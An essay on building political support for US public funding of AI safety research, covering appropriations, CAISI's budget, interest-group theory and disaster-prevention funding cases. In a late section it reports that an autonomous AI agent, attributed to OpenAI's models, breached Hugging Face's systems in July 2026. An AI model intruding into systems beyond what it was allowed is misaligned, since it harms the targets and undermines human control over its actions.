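# Building political constituencies to sustain public funding of AI safety research

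## How Congress funds research, and what AI safety receives

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable, controllable and aligned with human intentions, and to measure their dangers. For example, a project might test whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen, or trace which parts of a model's internal computation produce a false answer. AI companies do much of this work themselves, philanthropic foundations fund more of it at universities and non-profit laboratories, and governments still fund only a small part. Whether government funding lasts depends largely on politics, because legislators vote on research budgets every year and find it easiest to cut a programme when nobody who matters to them would notice.

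One economic argument for public funding is that any single company has reason to spend less on a good test for dangerous capabilities than the public would want, because the test, once published, helps every developer and regulator, including those who paid nothing towards it. A developer that measures the dangers of its own product also has a conflict of interest when it finds some. Governments need the results too, since they buy AI systems and worry about foreign ones. However, the leading companies have money, staff and access to unreleased models that no public laboratory can match, and a taxpayer might fairly ask why they should not pay to check their own products. That objection is strongest against public funding for routine testing and much weaker against funding for research into testing methods, which no company owns.

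The United States is a useful case because Congress sets research budgets in unusual detail. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office that evaluates advanced AI systems for the federal government, illustrates the whole process. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

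### From request to grant

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), shows how work on different years' budgets overlaps. In June 2026, three were in progress: the executive branch was still reviewing the agency's 2026 spending plan, Congress was working on the 2027 budget, and NIST was preparing its 2028 request.

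The president's budget request comes first. An agency drafts it, its department and then the White House Office of Management and Budget adjust it to the administration's priorities, and the president sends the result to Congress. The request is not binding. For fiscal 2026 the president proposed cutting the agencies in NIST's spending bill by an average of 18 per cent, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, but Congress kept the bill's total about level. A request still matters to a small programme because committee members learn from it that the administration wants the money, and they can use its figure as a starting point.

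An authorisation is a law that creates a programme or permits a level of spending but doesn't supply the money, and actual funding can fall far below the permitted level. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorised $18.9 billion for fiscal 2027 for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research. The president asked for $4.0 billion. Both figures come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the charter, or briefing paper, for a hearing in July. CAISI had money before it had its own authorisation. The same committee approved a bill to write the office into statute only in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

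The appropriation is the annual law that supplies the money. It covers only about a quarter of federal spending, because most of the rest, such as Social Security, Medicare and interest on the debt, continues under standing law without a yearly vote. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each split that quarter among twelve bills. NIST and NSF are in the same bill as NASA, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, and they compete with those agencies for money because each bill has a fixed total. The law gives little detail. For example, the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House bill for fiscal 2027, gives NIST's research account a single sum of $1 billion and does not mention CAISI in its paragraphs on NIST.

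Congress divides the money more finely in report language, the committee text that accompanies an appropriation. Report language is not statute, but Congress often adds a clause giving the final explanatory statement formal standing on how agencies allocate the funds; the Congressional Record's *Volume 172, Number 10* (2026) has an example from another spending package. Report language constrains agencies most when it includes a dollar amount. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, any item with a dollar figure in a committee report counts as a "program, project, and activity", and an agency must follow a formal procedure to move money out of it. NIST's own bill for fiscal 2026 came with a similar rule, which required agencies to get the committees' approval before reducing a listed item. Language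 without a figure constrains agencies much less. For example, the House report for 2027, quoted in COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), "encourages" NSF to support research on AI's implications for society, which NSF could satisfy by doing very little.

Earmarks, which are funds that legislators direct to named local projects, are better protected than either. The text of the House bill sets aside $274.6 million of NIST's research account for them, ties the money to a table of named projects, and forbids NIST to transfer it to anything else.

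After the president signs an appropriations bill, the agency has 45 days to send the committees a spending plan, which they use as the baseline for judging later changes. The fiscal 2026 deadline fell in March, but NIST's plan was still under executive review in mid-June. Such delays can shrink a programme without a vote. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend appropriated funds.

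In the last step, agencies spend or award the money, and a safety researcher can be turned down even in a year when Congress funded research generously. Some of the money pays government staff (the 2027 request included 34 new posts for NIST's AI work), while NSF awards most of its budget to universities through competitions. NSF estimated that under the 2027 request, the share of proposals it funds would fall from 18 to 7 per cent. Since August 2025, an executive order has also required senior appointees to review discretionary awards.

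Congress seldom finishes its spending bills by the 1 October deadline. When it misses the deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level; without one they shut down. In fiscal 2026, a record shutdown was followed by a stopgap that held funding flat for NSF and several other research agencies, according to *Gil on the Hill*, a column from the Federation of American Scientists. Legislators can write in exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* mentions a continuing resolution that raised funding for two Justice Department accounts. But somebody has to fight for each exception, and a small office hoping to grow will normally get the previous year's funding again.

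### CAISI's money, fiscal 2024 to 2027

The Senate's fiscal 2024 bill would have raised funding for NIST's measurement laboratories and research by $68 million, and the House's by $15 million, according to FAS's *Tracking AI Provisions in FY24 Appropriations Bills*. Congress never passed a regular appropriations bill for NIST for fiscal 2025, and a continuing resolution covered the whole year.

The fiscal 2026 law passed in January 2026 by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. In the accompanying statement, negotiators directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to" $10 million was to expand that work through CAISI. NIST would defy the committees if it spent less than $55 million in total, but it could spend nothing on CAISI and still comply.

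Even groups that follow this funding closely misstate its terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for NIST's budget, announced that the bill allotted "up to $55 million" for the agency's AI work, when $55 million was the minimum. In April 2026, the group and 25 other organisations told House appropriators in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* that Congress had "allocated" $10 million to CAISI, though CAISI could receive less than that maximum. They asked for more than both amounts, without naming a figure.

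By then the administration had also asked for more. Its fiscal 2027 request combined a much larger CAISI with a much smaller NIST. Official documents put CAISI's new total at either $27 million or $28 million, depending on how they count a $17.0 million increase for NIST's AI work, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. Gates and Szakal add the whole increase to CAISI's existing $11.0 million, which gives $28.0 million. The House Science Committee first subtracts $0.947 million of "adjustments" to the 2026 base, which leaves $16.053 million for expanding CAISI and a total of $27 million. The lower figure is probably the better guide to new work, since such adjustments generally cover pay and other running costs.

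Neither document explains why the starting point of $11.0 million is above the $10 million ceiling. Perhaps the ceiling applied only to the money for expansion, and CAISI also draws on the rest of NIST's AI budget.

About $11 million of the requested increase was for evaluating American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million was for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", a phrase that fits CAISI's change of mission in 2025. The same request proposed cutting $28 million from NIST's quantum work and $19 million from its biotechnology work, and ending a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers.

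The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee did not publish its text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), until 12 November. The text is a draft for markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, and its first page still has a blank date in June. The committee majority's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. The table compares these proposals with the 2026 law, using NIST's figures where it has published them.

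| $ million | 2026 law | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | 2027 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 | about 1,100 |
| NIST without earmarks | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 | no figure in summary |
| NIST's AI work | at least 55 (NIST counts 56.0) | 73.0 | no figure in bill's NIST section | no figure in summary |
| CAISI | up to 10 (NIST counts 11.0) | 27 or 28 | no figure in bill's NIST section | no figure in summary |

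These documents don't show what either committee would give CAISI, because a sum that small belongs in report language. The House bill cuts NIST's total by 30 per cent, or by 13 per cent excluding earmarks, which account for more than half of the fall. It gives the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested, so to fund the whole CAISI increase, the House would have to take money from other laboratory work. Legislators put $663.2 million of earmarks into NIST's 2026 budget, about sixty times what NIST counts as CAISI's share.

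In early December 2026, Congress had not finished the 2027 bill, and agencies were running on a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that House appropriators had backed a 20 per cent cut to NSF, while the Senate draft had a modest increase. If negotiators agree on a bill, CAISI's funding figure should appear in their joint statement. If the continuing resolution is extended instead, CAISI's funding will probably stay near its 2026 level, although the administration asked for more than twice that.

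### The rest of the public money

Totals for "AI research" are a poor guide to spending on safety. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), but that money is mainly for using AI rather than making it safe. NSF's request for 2027 includes $655.2 million for all kinds of AI, and the House Science Committee's breakdown has no separate line for safety. Amounts set aside for narrower topics have been much smaller. In its fiscal 2024 bill, for example, the House proposed $20 million for NSF research on AI explainability, the study of why a system gives the answers it does.

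Spending by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, is even harder to count. DARPA has funded work on explainable AI and on protecting AI systems from deception, but it is debatable whether making a military system dependable is safety research in the sense used here. Any total that leaves DARPA out is too low by an unknown amount.

The countable part of federal spending on AI safety research is somewhere around $20 million to $90 million a year, excluding anything from DARPA, the Energy Department or the intelligence agencies. The low estimate adds CAISI's $11 million to 1 per cent of NSF's AI money, for a total of about $18 million. The high estimate adds all $56 million of NIST's AI work to 5 per cent of NSF's AI money, for a total of about $89 million. The NSF percentages are guesses, and the totals mix a 2026 budget with a 2027 request. Most of the spread comes from whether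 to count NIST's AI work outside CAISI.

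## What a political constituency is

A programme as small as CAISI can lose its money without most voters hearing about it, so a lot depends on who does hear. A constituency, in the sense that matters for budgets, is a set of people or bodies who pass three tests. They would notice a cut. They have an organisation through which they can act together. And they have leverage, meaning that they can make legislators pay for the cut or reward them for preventing it, whether with votes, campaign money, publicity or useful help. (The word also means the district that elects a legislator. The two senses overlap, because members of Congress listen hardest to people from home.)

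Popularity doesn't meet this definition, because someone can tell a pollster that they favour AI safety research and never learn how much funding CAISI received last year. Need doesn't meet it either, since the people who badly need a programme may never have heard of it. A single powerful ally can help a great deal, as the president's request to more than double CAISI's budget shows, but allies leave office or change their minds. The same administration had changed the office's name and mission in 2025, and Congress let the change stand.

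### Who organises and who doesn't

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why many groups with a shared interest never organise. If a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group with a lot at stake, one member's share of the benefit may exceed the whole cost of the campaign, and then somebody will pay for it. In a group of millions, each member's share is far smaller than the cost.

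NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which funds centres that advise small manufacturers, fits Olson's argument well. Its $175 million a year costs each American about 50 cents, too little for any taxpayer to fight over. Split among 51 centres, the money averages about $3.4 million each before deducting NIST's own costs, and some centres might close without it. CAISI costs each American about three cents, but it doesn't fund a similar set of local bodies.

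Olson argued that the large groups that do organise usually offer members something outsiders can't have, such as insurance or a professional journal, and spend part of the subscriptions on lobbying. This doesn't easily explain environmental and consumer groups. Jack Walker, a political scientist who surveyed American interest groups around 1980, found that most citizen groups had started with money from foundations, rich individuals or other patrons. So people with a widely shared interest can organise, but they often need outside funding for the first few years.

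The political scientist James Q. Wilson also considered the people who bear a policy's costs. In *Political Organizations* (1973) and later work, he sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many.

| | Costs spread over many | Costs fall on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread over many** | Majoritarian politics (Social Security) | Entrepreneurial politics (car safety rules) |
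| **Benefits go to a few** | Client politics (rules that shielded airlines from new competitors) | Interest-group politics (labour law, with unions against employers) |

In client politics, the beneficiaries lobby and the people who pay hardly notice, as with the manufacturing centres. In entrepreneurial politics, the public has much less reason to organise than the industry it opposes, so it usually needs someone like Ralph Nader, the campaigner for safer cars, to rouse it. In majoritarian politics, no group has much reason to organise for or against a policy, and the outcome depends on whether politicians and the public think the policy is worthwhile.

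Publicly funded AI safety research belongs in the majoritarian category. Taxpayers share the cost, at a few cents each, and if the research prevents an accident or an attack, nearly everyone benefits, including foreigners and future generations, who have no vote.

Researchers and testing firms receive the grants and contracts, which is an argument for the client box instead, but there are few of them and the public sums are small. They also have less to lose than the staff of a manufacturing centre in Maine, because many could find work at AI companies or money from foundations if the government stopped paying.

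The case for the entrepreneurial box is stronger. Once officials use test results to delay or restrict a product, the cost falls on a few very rich companies. That is a cost of regulation, not research, but companies can see that research may lead to regulation. AI safety research could therefore face organised opposition before it has organised supporters.

### How programmes acquire defenders

Public spending can create a constituency for a policy by giving people a stake in it. Political scientists call this policy feedback. The best-known American example is Social Security, the federal pension. Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that it made older people unusually active in politics by giving them a steady income, free time in retirement and a common interest in one programme.

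Public funding creates a constituency only if recipients know that the government is paying and the sum matters to them. Suzanne Mettler found in *The Submerged State* (2011) that many Americans who had used government benefits delivered through the tax system said they had never used a government programme. A company that avoids a security failure by using a method NIST published may also not know that the method came from the government.

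Congress created the Manufacturing Extension Partnership in 1988, expecting each centre to support itself within six years on royalties and fees from federal laboratories' technology, and banned federal funding after that. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership Program* (2021) recounts that small firms turned out to want ordinary equipment and business advice instead of this technology. The network grew from three centres in 1989 to 70 by 1996, partly because NIST took over 36 that the Defense Department had funded. According to *Manufacturing Extension Partnership Program* (Schacht, 2012), Congress suspended the six-year limit in its fiscal 1997 and 1998 spending laws and then abolished it.

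The failure of the royalty plan was a good reason to reconsider the limit, so these dates don't prove that the centres' lobbying removed it. But by the late 1990s, enforcing the original deal would have meant ending funding for centres across the country.

### More than two decades of attempts to end one programme

Presidents have since tried repeatedly to do that. In ten of the nineteen budgets from fiscal 2003 to 2021, the president asked for less than half of what the programme had received the year before. Congress made a cut that deep only once, in 2004, and reversed it the next year. The table lists some of the main confrontations, using figures from the Congressional Research Service and, for 2027, from Gates and Szakal.

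| Fiscal year | President | Request, $ million | Congress, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | George W. Bush | 12.9 | 105.9 |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 2005 | George W. Bush | 39.2 | 107.5 |
| 2009 | George W. Bush | 4.0 | 110.0 |
| 2018 | Trump | 6.0 | 140.0 |
| 2021 | Trump | 0 | 150.0 |
| 2027 | Trump | 0 | 175.0 (House committee only) |

The programme's supporters were better at defending it than at enlarging it. Between 2003 and 2021 its funding grew by 1.95 per cent a year, about the same as inflation.

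They won even though the programme's merits were disputed. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office listed abolition as a way to save money, and noted surveys in which about half of the centres' clients said they could get the same services elsewhere, though at a higher price. A study by the W.E. Upjohn Institute put the return at 13.4 to 1, but it relied on surveys in which clients reported their own results. Whatever their quality as evidence, those surveys are politically useful because they give supporters new sales and job figures every year.

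The fight that began in 2025 shows more clearly who defends the programme. On 1 April, NIST told ten centres that it would not renew their funding. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next Republican administration, had called for ending federal support for the programme, as The Century Foundation noted in *Safeguarding the MEP Program Is Critical to Revitalizing American Manufacturing*. Maine's centre stood to lose $1.16 million a year. Its staff began contacting possible supporters, according to *Key manufacturing resource in Maine could lose all federal funding* (2025). Manufacturing Dive reported that 86 House Democrats sent a joint letter of protest on 9 April. On 15 April, NIST told congressional offices that it would fund the ten centres until the end of the fiscal year. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, although officials attributed the reversal only to further review.

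It didn't settle the matter. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that the programme was outdated, and NIST then informed 11 centres that they could spend only a twelfth of their awards until they accepted new conditions, including a plan to wind down. In December, the Office of Senator Peters (2025) published a letter to NIST from 29 senators, none of them Republican, that sets out the whole sequence. Ten of its 22 footnotes cite briefings or papers from the centres' trade association, the American Small Manufacturers Coalition, which had compiled a dated chronology of notices and emails that few Senate offices would have assembled on their own.

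Republicans defended the programme too, mostly through spending bills. The fiscal 2026 law gave it $175 million and barred NIST from reducing the number of centres. In March 2026, Mike Kelly, a Pennsylvania Republican, and James McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a letter asking for the same sum for fiscal 2027. They also took the unusual step of requesting detailed instructions in the bill itself, because earlier report language had no effect (Kelly and McGovern, 2026, *Support Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP) Funding in FY 2027*).

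The president's 2027 budget request included no money for the programme. IndustryWeek's *Trump's New Budget Eliminates MEPs; Eight States Without Contracts* (2026) quotes the White House's explanation that the programme was "underperforming and unnecessary" and had turned to promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. The coalition's president replied that whoever wrote this didn't understand what the centres do. In May the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee restored all $175 million. The same bill cut NIST's own laboratories by $119 million from their 2026 level, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*.

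The centres' supporters have had much less success in getting the Commerce Department to pay on time. Nine states with an April 2026 deadline were still waiting for contracts that month, and *13 Manufacturing Extension Partnerships in Funding Limbo* (Putre, 2026) found more delays in July. Nearly 90 per cent of the centres have frozen hiring or laid off staff, according to *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), a summary of a bill to force the department to keep funding them. Two Democrats and both of Ohio's Republican senators lead the bill. Ohio's funding returned in September, with the Ohio Manufacturers' Association replacing the state government as administrator (Putre, 2026, *Ohio Manufacturing Extension Partnership Funding Restored*). So the programme has a constituency by all three tests, but that constituency has much more influence over appropriators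 than over the officials who sign the contracts.

### Would anyone have done this for CAISI?

Nobody has had to defend CAISI's budget in the same way, because the budget request that would have ended the manufacturing programme would also have increased CAISI's funding. We can still compare the political support each could have drawn on.

If someone proposed abolishing CAISI, the 26 organisations that asked House appropriators for more money in April 2026 would surely object. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, might object too. In June the House Science Committee approved his bill to write the office into law, Roll Call reported. CAISI's supporters therefore pass the test of noticing and, at least in Washington, the test of organisation.

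CAISI has less leverage than the manufacturing centres. Every senator has a manufacturing centre in their state. State governments and client firms share the centres' costs and have their own reasons to object to cuts. The centres' staff are not federal employees and can lobby with non-federal money, whereas federal law restricts how CAISI's employees may lobby for their own budget. Most members of Congress could vote to abolish CAISI without hearing from an employer in their district.

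The comparison supports only a rough guess about what would have happened if the budget had requested nothing for CAISI. Supporters would have sent letters, and a few determined members would have defended the office. Congress might well have kept about $10 million in the bill, because the sum is so small and the office tests Chinese models. It would have been much less likely to forbid any reorganisation of the office, as it did for the manufacturing centres.

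CAISI's growth could also create opponents. When NIST dropped the ten centres in April 2025, it said this was to move money and staff to fields such as AI and quantum science. NIST was referring to AI in general rather than safety research, but a centre director who received the letter had little reason to care about the difference.

### Research that experts support and voters ignore

Some research has kept its public funding for decades without a network like the manufacturers'. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, for more than twenty years before its first detection in 2015. NIST's laboratories have maintained measurement standards since 1901 with hardly any public following. Even in fiscal 2026, when the administration sought deep cuts to research, Congress reduced the NSF's budget by only about 3.4 per cent, according to figures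 in ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Perhaps a cheap programme needs only the agreement of scientists, officials and a few committee leaders. If so, supporters of AI safety research would do better to persuade those few dozen people than to build a constituency.

Elite agreement may explain most of CAISI's progress so far, but it protects research best when nobody powerful wants the money or dislikes the work. NIST's laboratories have about as much expert support as any research in government, yet the House committee cut them by 14 per cent in the bill that spared the manufacturing centres. Particle physicists had strong official backing for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion.

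Some of what looks like elite consensus is a constituency that the public doesn't see. For example, universities in every state receive money from the National Science Foundation and employ people to watch the agency's budget.

There is less agreement about AI safety research than about measurement science. Experts dispute how serious the largest risks are, and two successive administrations have given the same small office different missions. Elite support may be enough to keep $10 million in the budget while the White House wants it there, but it would do much less to protect a programme ten times the size, or one that had just published an embarrassing result about a major company's new model.

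## Why research on rare disasters struggles to keep supporters

The supporters of NIST's manufacturing centres can show a senator a factory that the money helped. People who want money for research on rare disasters have nothing like that to show, because the result they are after is that something doesn't happen. A pessimistic argument starts from this difficulty:

Premise 1: When prevention works, a disaster does less harm or never comes, and nobody can see how bad it would have been.

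Premise 2: The benefit goes to nearly everyone, in small and uncertain shares.

Premise 3: As Olson argued, people in that position seldom organise.

Premise 4: Politicians put money where organised groups or frightened voters want it.

Conclusion: Money for prevention rises after a scare and drains away once people stop being afraid.

May (1991), in *Reconsidering Policy Design*, described a continuum from policies with publics to those without, and argued that the two ends present different problems of design and implementation. Pensions, whose recipients are organised, are near one end, and earthquake safety is near the other. Experts and officials in earthquake safety are freer to design what they think best, but few outsiders will help them carry it out or defend its budget.

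### What voters reward

The claim about voters can be tested, at least for natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal spending in about 3,100 US counties to the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They classed spending as relief if it dealt with a disaster afterwards, such as compensation for lost crops, and as preparedness if it came beforehand, such as flood control. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending over the previous three years, controlling for disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county. They also controlled for each county's usual leanings and the national swing at each election, so in effect they compared each county with itself at other elections.

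Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one presidential term and about $15 in the long run. Both estimates are rough. Given its standard error, the $7 figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, and additional projects may prevent less damage per dollar than the average if the government has already funded the best ones.

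Federal spending fitted these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, it averaged $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness. Relief spending rose in counties that suffered more damage, but preparedness spending didn't. That is bad for prevention, and it also counts against the pessimistic argument, because most of the money a disaster brings goes to the victims.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations. Voters gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within one president's term, or for very large ones, so confusion about who deserved the credit is probably not the main reason. When they separated payments to individuals from relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, they found that only the payments to individuals won votes. Voters may therefore care less about whether money is spent before or after a disaster than about whether they receive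 any of it, and AI safety research pays very few people directly.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that the public does want prevention. In national surveys in 2021 and 2023, large majorities supported spending more on it, even if that meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and were more inclined to reward hypothetical candidates for it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as others. Gilens and his colleagues suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention spending, and that officials underestimate how much voters value it.

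Both findings could be right. People surveyed about a hypothetical candidate learn what the candidate spent, and people voting on a ballot measure read the question on the ballot, but hardly anyone voting in a presidential election knows what the government spent on flood control. If this explains the difference, voters lack someone to tell them about prevention, which is one of the things a constituency does.

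### Earthquakes: a programme that survived and shrank

Congress created the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program in 1977. Two California Democrats, Senator Alan Cranston and Representative George Brown, led the effort. An earthquake near Los Angeles had killed more than 60 people in 1971. In 1975 Chinese officials had evacuated the city of Haicheng shortly before a large earthquake, and many American scientists hoped to learn to make such predictions too.

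Seismologists still can't predict earthquakes. The US Geological Survey forecast that a moderate earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, by 1993, but it didn't come until 2004. The federal earthquake programme has still lasted for nearly half a century, and it has paid for better hazard maps, monitoring and building standards. The pessimistic argument is therefore wrong if it means that research on rare disasters can't survive.

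The programme did lose ground to inflation, though. The 1977 law authorised up to $56 million for fiscal 1978, rising to $82 million for fiscal 1980, or about $220 million and $254 million in 2019 prices. Congress let the authorisation lapse in 2009 and didn't renew it until 2018, when it allowed about $152 million a year, which in real terms was 31 per cent below the 1978 ceiling and 40 per cent below the 1980 one. Actual spending can differ from these ceilings, but in the mid-1990s it was roughly $100 million a year (about $168 million in 2019 prices), which shows no sign of growth either.

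This is surprising, because the mid-1990s came just after two destructive California earthquakes, Loma Prieta in 1989 and Northridge in 1994. Healy and Malhotra's interviews offer a partial explanation. Officials at the Oakland office of the federal disaster agency told them that critics of the response to Loma Prieta had focused on failures to help victims, and that this had pushed the government towards relief.

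Congress has better protected one part of earthquake work, a West Coast warning system called ShakeAlert. It detects the first waves of an earthquake and can send an alert to phones seconds before the strongest shaking arrives. The president proposed ending its federal funding in fiscal 2018 and 2019, and Congress refused both times. Unlike most earthquake research, ShakeAlert offers a recognisable service to people in three states, whose members of Congress had an obvious reason to defend it.

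### Asteroids: a programme that grew

George Brown was also an early supporter of asteroid detection, so having a legislative champion doesn't fully explain the difference between the two fields. In 1994, as fragments of a comet were striking Jupiter, the House Science Committee, which Brown chaired, told NASA to plan a survey of large objects that might hit the Earth. NASA committed in 1998 to finding 90 per cent of those at least a kilometre across within ten years. In a 2005 law named after Brown, Congress set a harder target of finding 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020.

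Congress provided little money for this at first, and NASA had found only about 40 per cent of the smaller objects by the deadline. But the budget eventually rose a great deal. The figures below are approximate, and the last one covers all of NASA's planetary defence work, including a spacecraft to test whether a collision could deflect an asteroid.

| Fiscal year | $ million | What had changed |
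|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 | NASA had the 2005 target but no large new budget for it |
| 2012 | 20 | President Obama had proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | 40 | Chelyabinsk explosion; NASA plan to capture an asteroid |
| 2019 | 150 | NASA was building the deflection spacecraft |

On 15 February 2013, an object about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Nobody had detected it beforehand. The explosion injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass, and killed none. The House Science Committee held hearings within weeks, and the asteroid detection budget doubled in the next fiscal year. But the budget had already grown fivefold before the explosion, and NASA also wanted more detection to find a suitable asteroid to capture. The explosion probably contributed to the growth but is unlikely to explain most of it.

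The B612 Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by two former astronauts, tried to do the work with private donations. In 2012 it announced that it would build Sentinel, an infrared space telescope for finding asteroids, for about $450 million. At first it raised less than $2 million a year. NASA ended its agreement to support the mission in 2015 after B612 missed its milestones, and B612 later gave up the plan.

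In 2019, NASA took up a similar telescope, now called NEO Surveyor, which a team at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory had been proposing since the mid-2000s. When the administration tried to cut the mission's budget to about $40 million for fiscal 2023, Congress provided $90 million. NASA has since committed to launching it by June 2028 at a cost of about $1.2 billion. B612 may have helped by publicising the need, but its donors never came close to replacing government funding.

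Asteroid detection seems to have grown for practical reasons rather than out of fear. Congress had given NASA a numerical target and a deadline, so anyone could see how far short it had fallen. Engineers had a telescope design ready when money became available. The work took a small share of NASA's budget, and for several years it also served plans for human spaceflight. Earthquake research had no comparable target. Much of its benefit also depends on local governments enforcing building codes and owners paying for stronger buildings, so success creates costs for people who may resist them.

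The contrast between asteroid and earthquake funding is easy to exaggerate. Funding for asteroid detection grew so fast partly because it started from almost nothing, and in 2019 its parent programme's budget was about the same as the amount Congress had authorised for earthquakes.

### What a sudden disaster can do

Political scientists call an event such as Chelyabinsk a focusing event. John Kingdon popularised the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and Thomas Birkland gave it a stricter definition in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so officials can't quietly settle the issue before outsiders hear about it.

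A focusing event puts a subject on the agenda but doesn't determine what the government will do. Kingdon argued that policy changes only when attention to a problem coincides with a workable proposal and a favourable political moment. People who already have a proposal therefore gain the most. Even they can get less money than they hoped for, as campaigners for pandemic preparedness did after Covid-19.

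### The attack on Hugging Face

AI safety had an event of this kind in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He was arguing for openness and wide access to defensive AI, not for a larger public research budget.

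Jay Obernolte used the attack to argue for money, telling a House hearing on 22 July that it "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the office would eventually need close to $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* shows that he had settled on this figure before the attack. When the House Science Committee voted on his CAISI bill in June, he offered an amendment to authorise $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. The bill kept its original $20 million a year, less than the president had requested for CAISI for fiscal 2027.

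Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at the July hearing that CAISI could use more resources, especially to recruit people who could earn far more at AI companies. Kovac reported that Kratsios also told the committee overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

Other legislators responded by trying to control or investigate AI companies. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, House members had unveiled a "kill switch" bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add rules on containing models to a pending AI bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into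 OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

No regular appropriation had followed the attack by early December. House appropriators had approved their 2027 bill two months before it. The Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft afterward, with less for NIST than in 2026, but this is weak evidence about the attack's effect because the committee may have settled most of the figures by June. Congress has also had little time to act. After Chelyabinsk, it took about eleven months to pass the spending law that doubled the asteroid budget. A final 2027 or 2028 law that gives CAISI much more than the president requested before the attack would be better evidence that the attack brought in money.

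### Where AI differs from earthquakes and asteroids

AI incidents are likely to be more frequent than large earthquakes or asteroid strikes, so supporters of AI safety research may get several chances a decade to make their case, rather than one a generation. But people could also get used to frequent small incidents, and a contained attack on a software company is far less vivid to most voters than a collapsed motorway.

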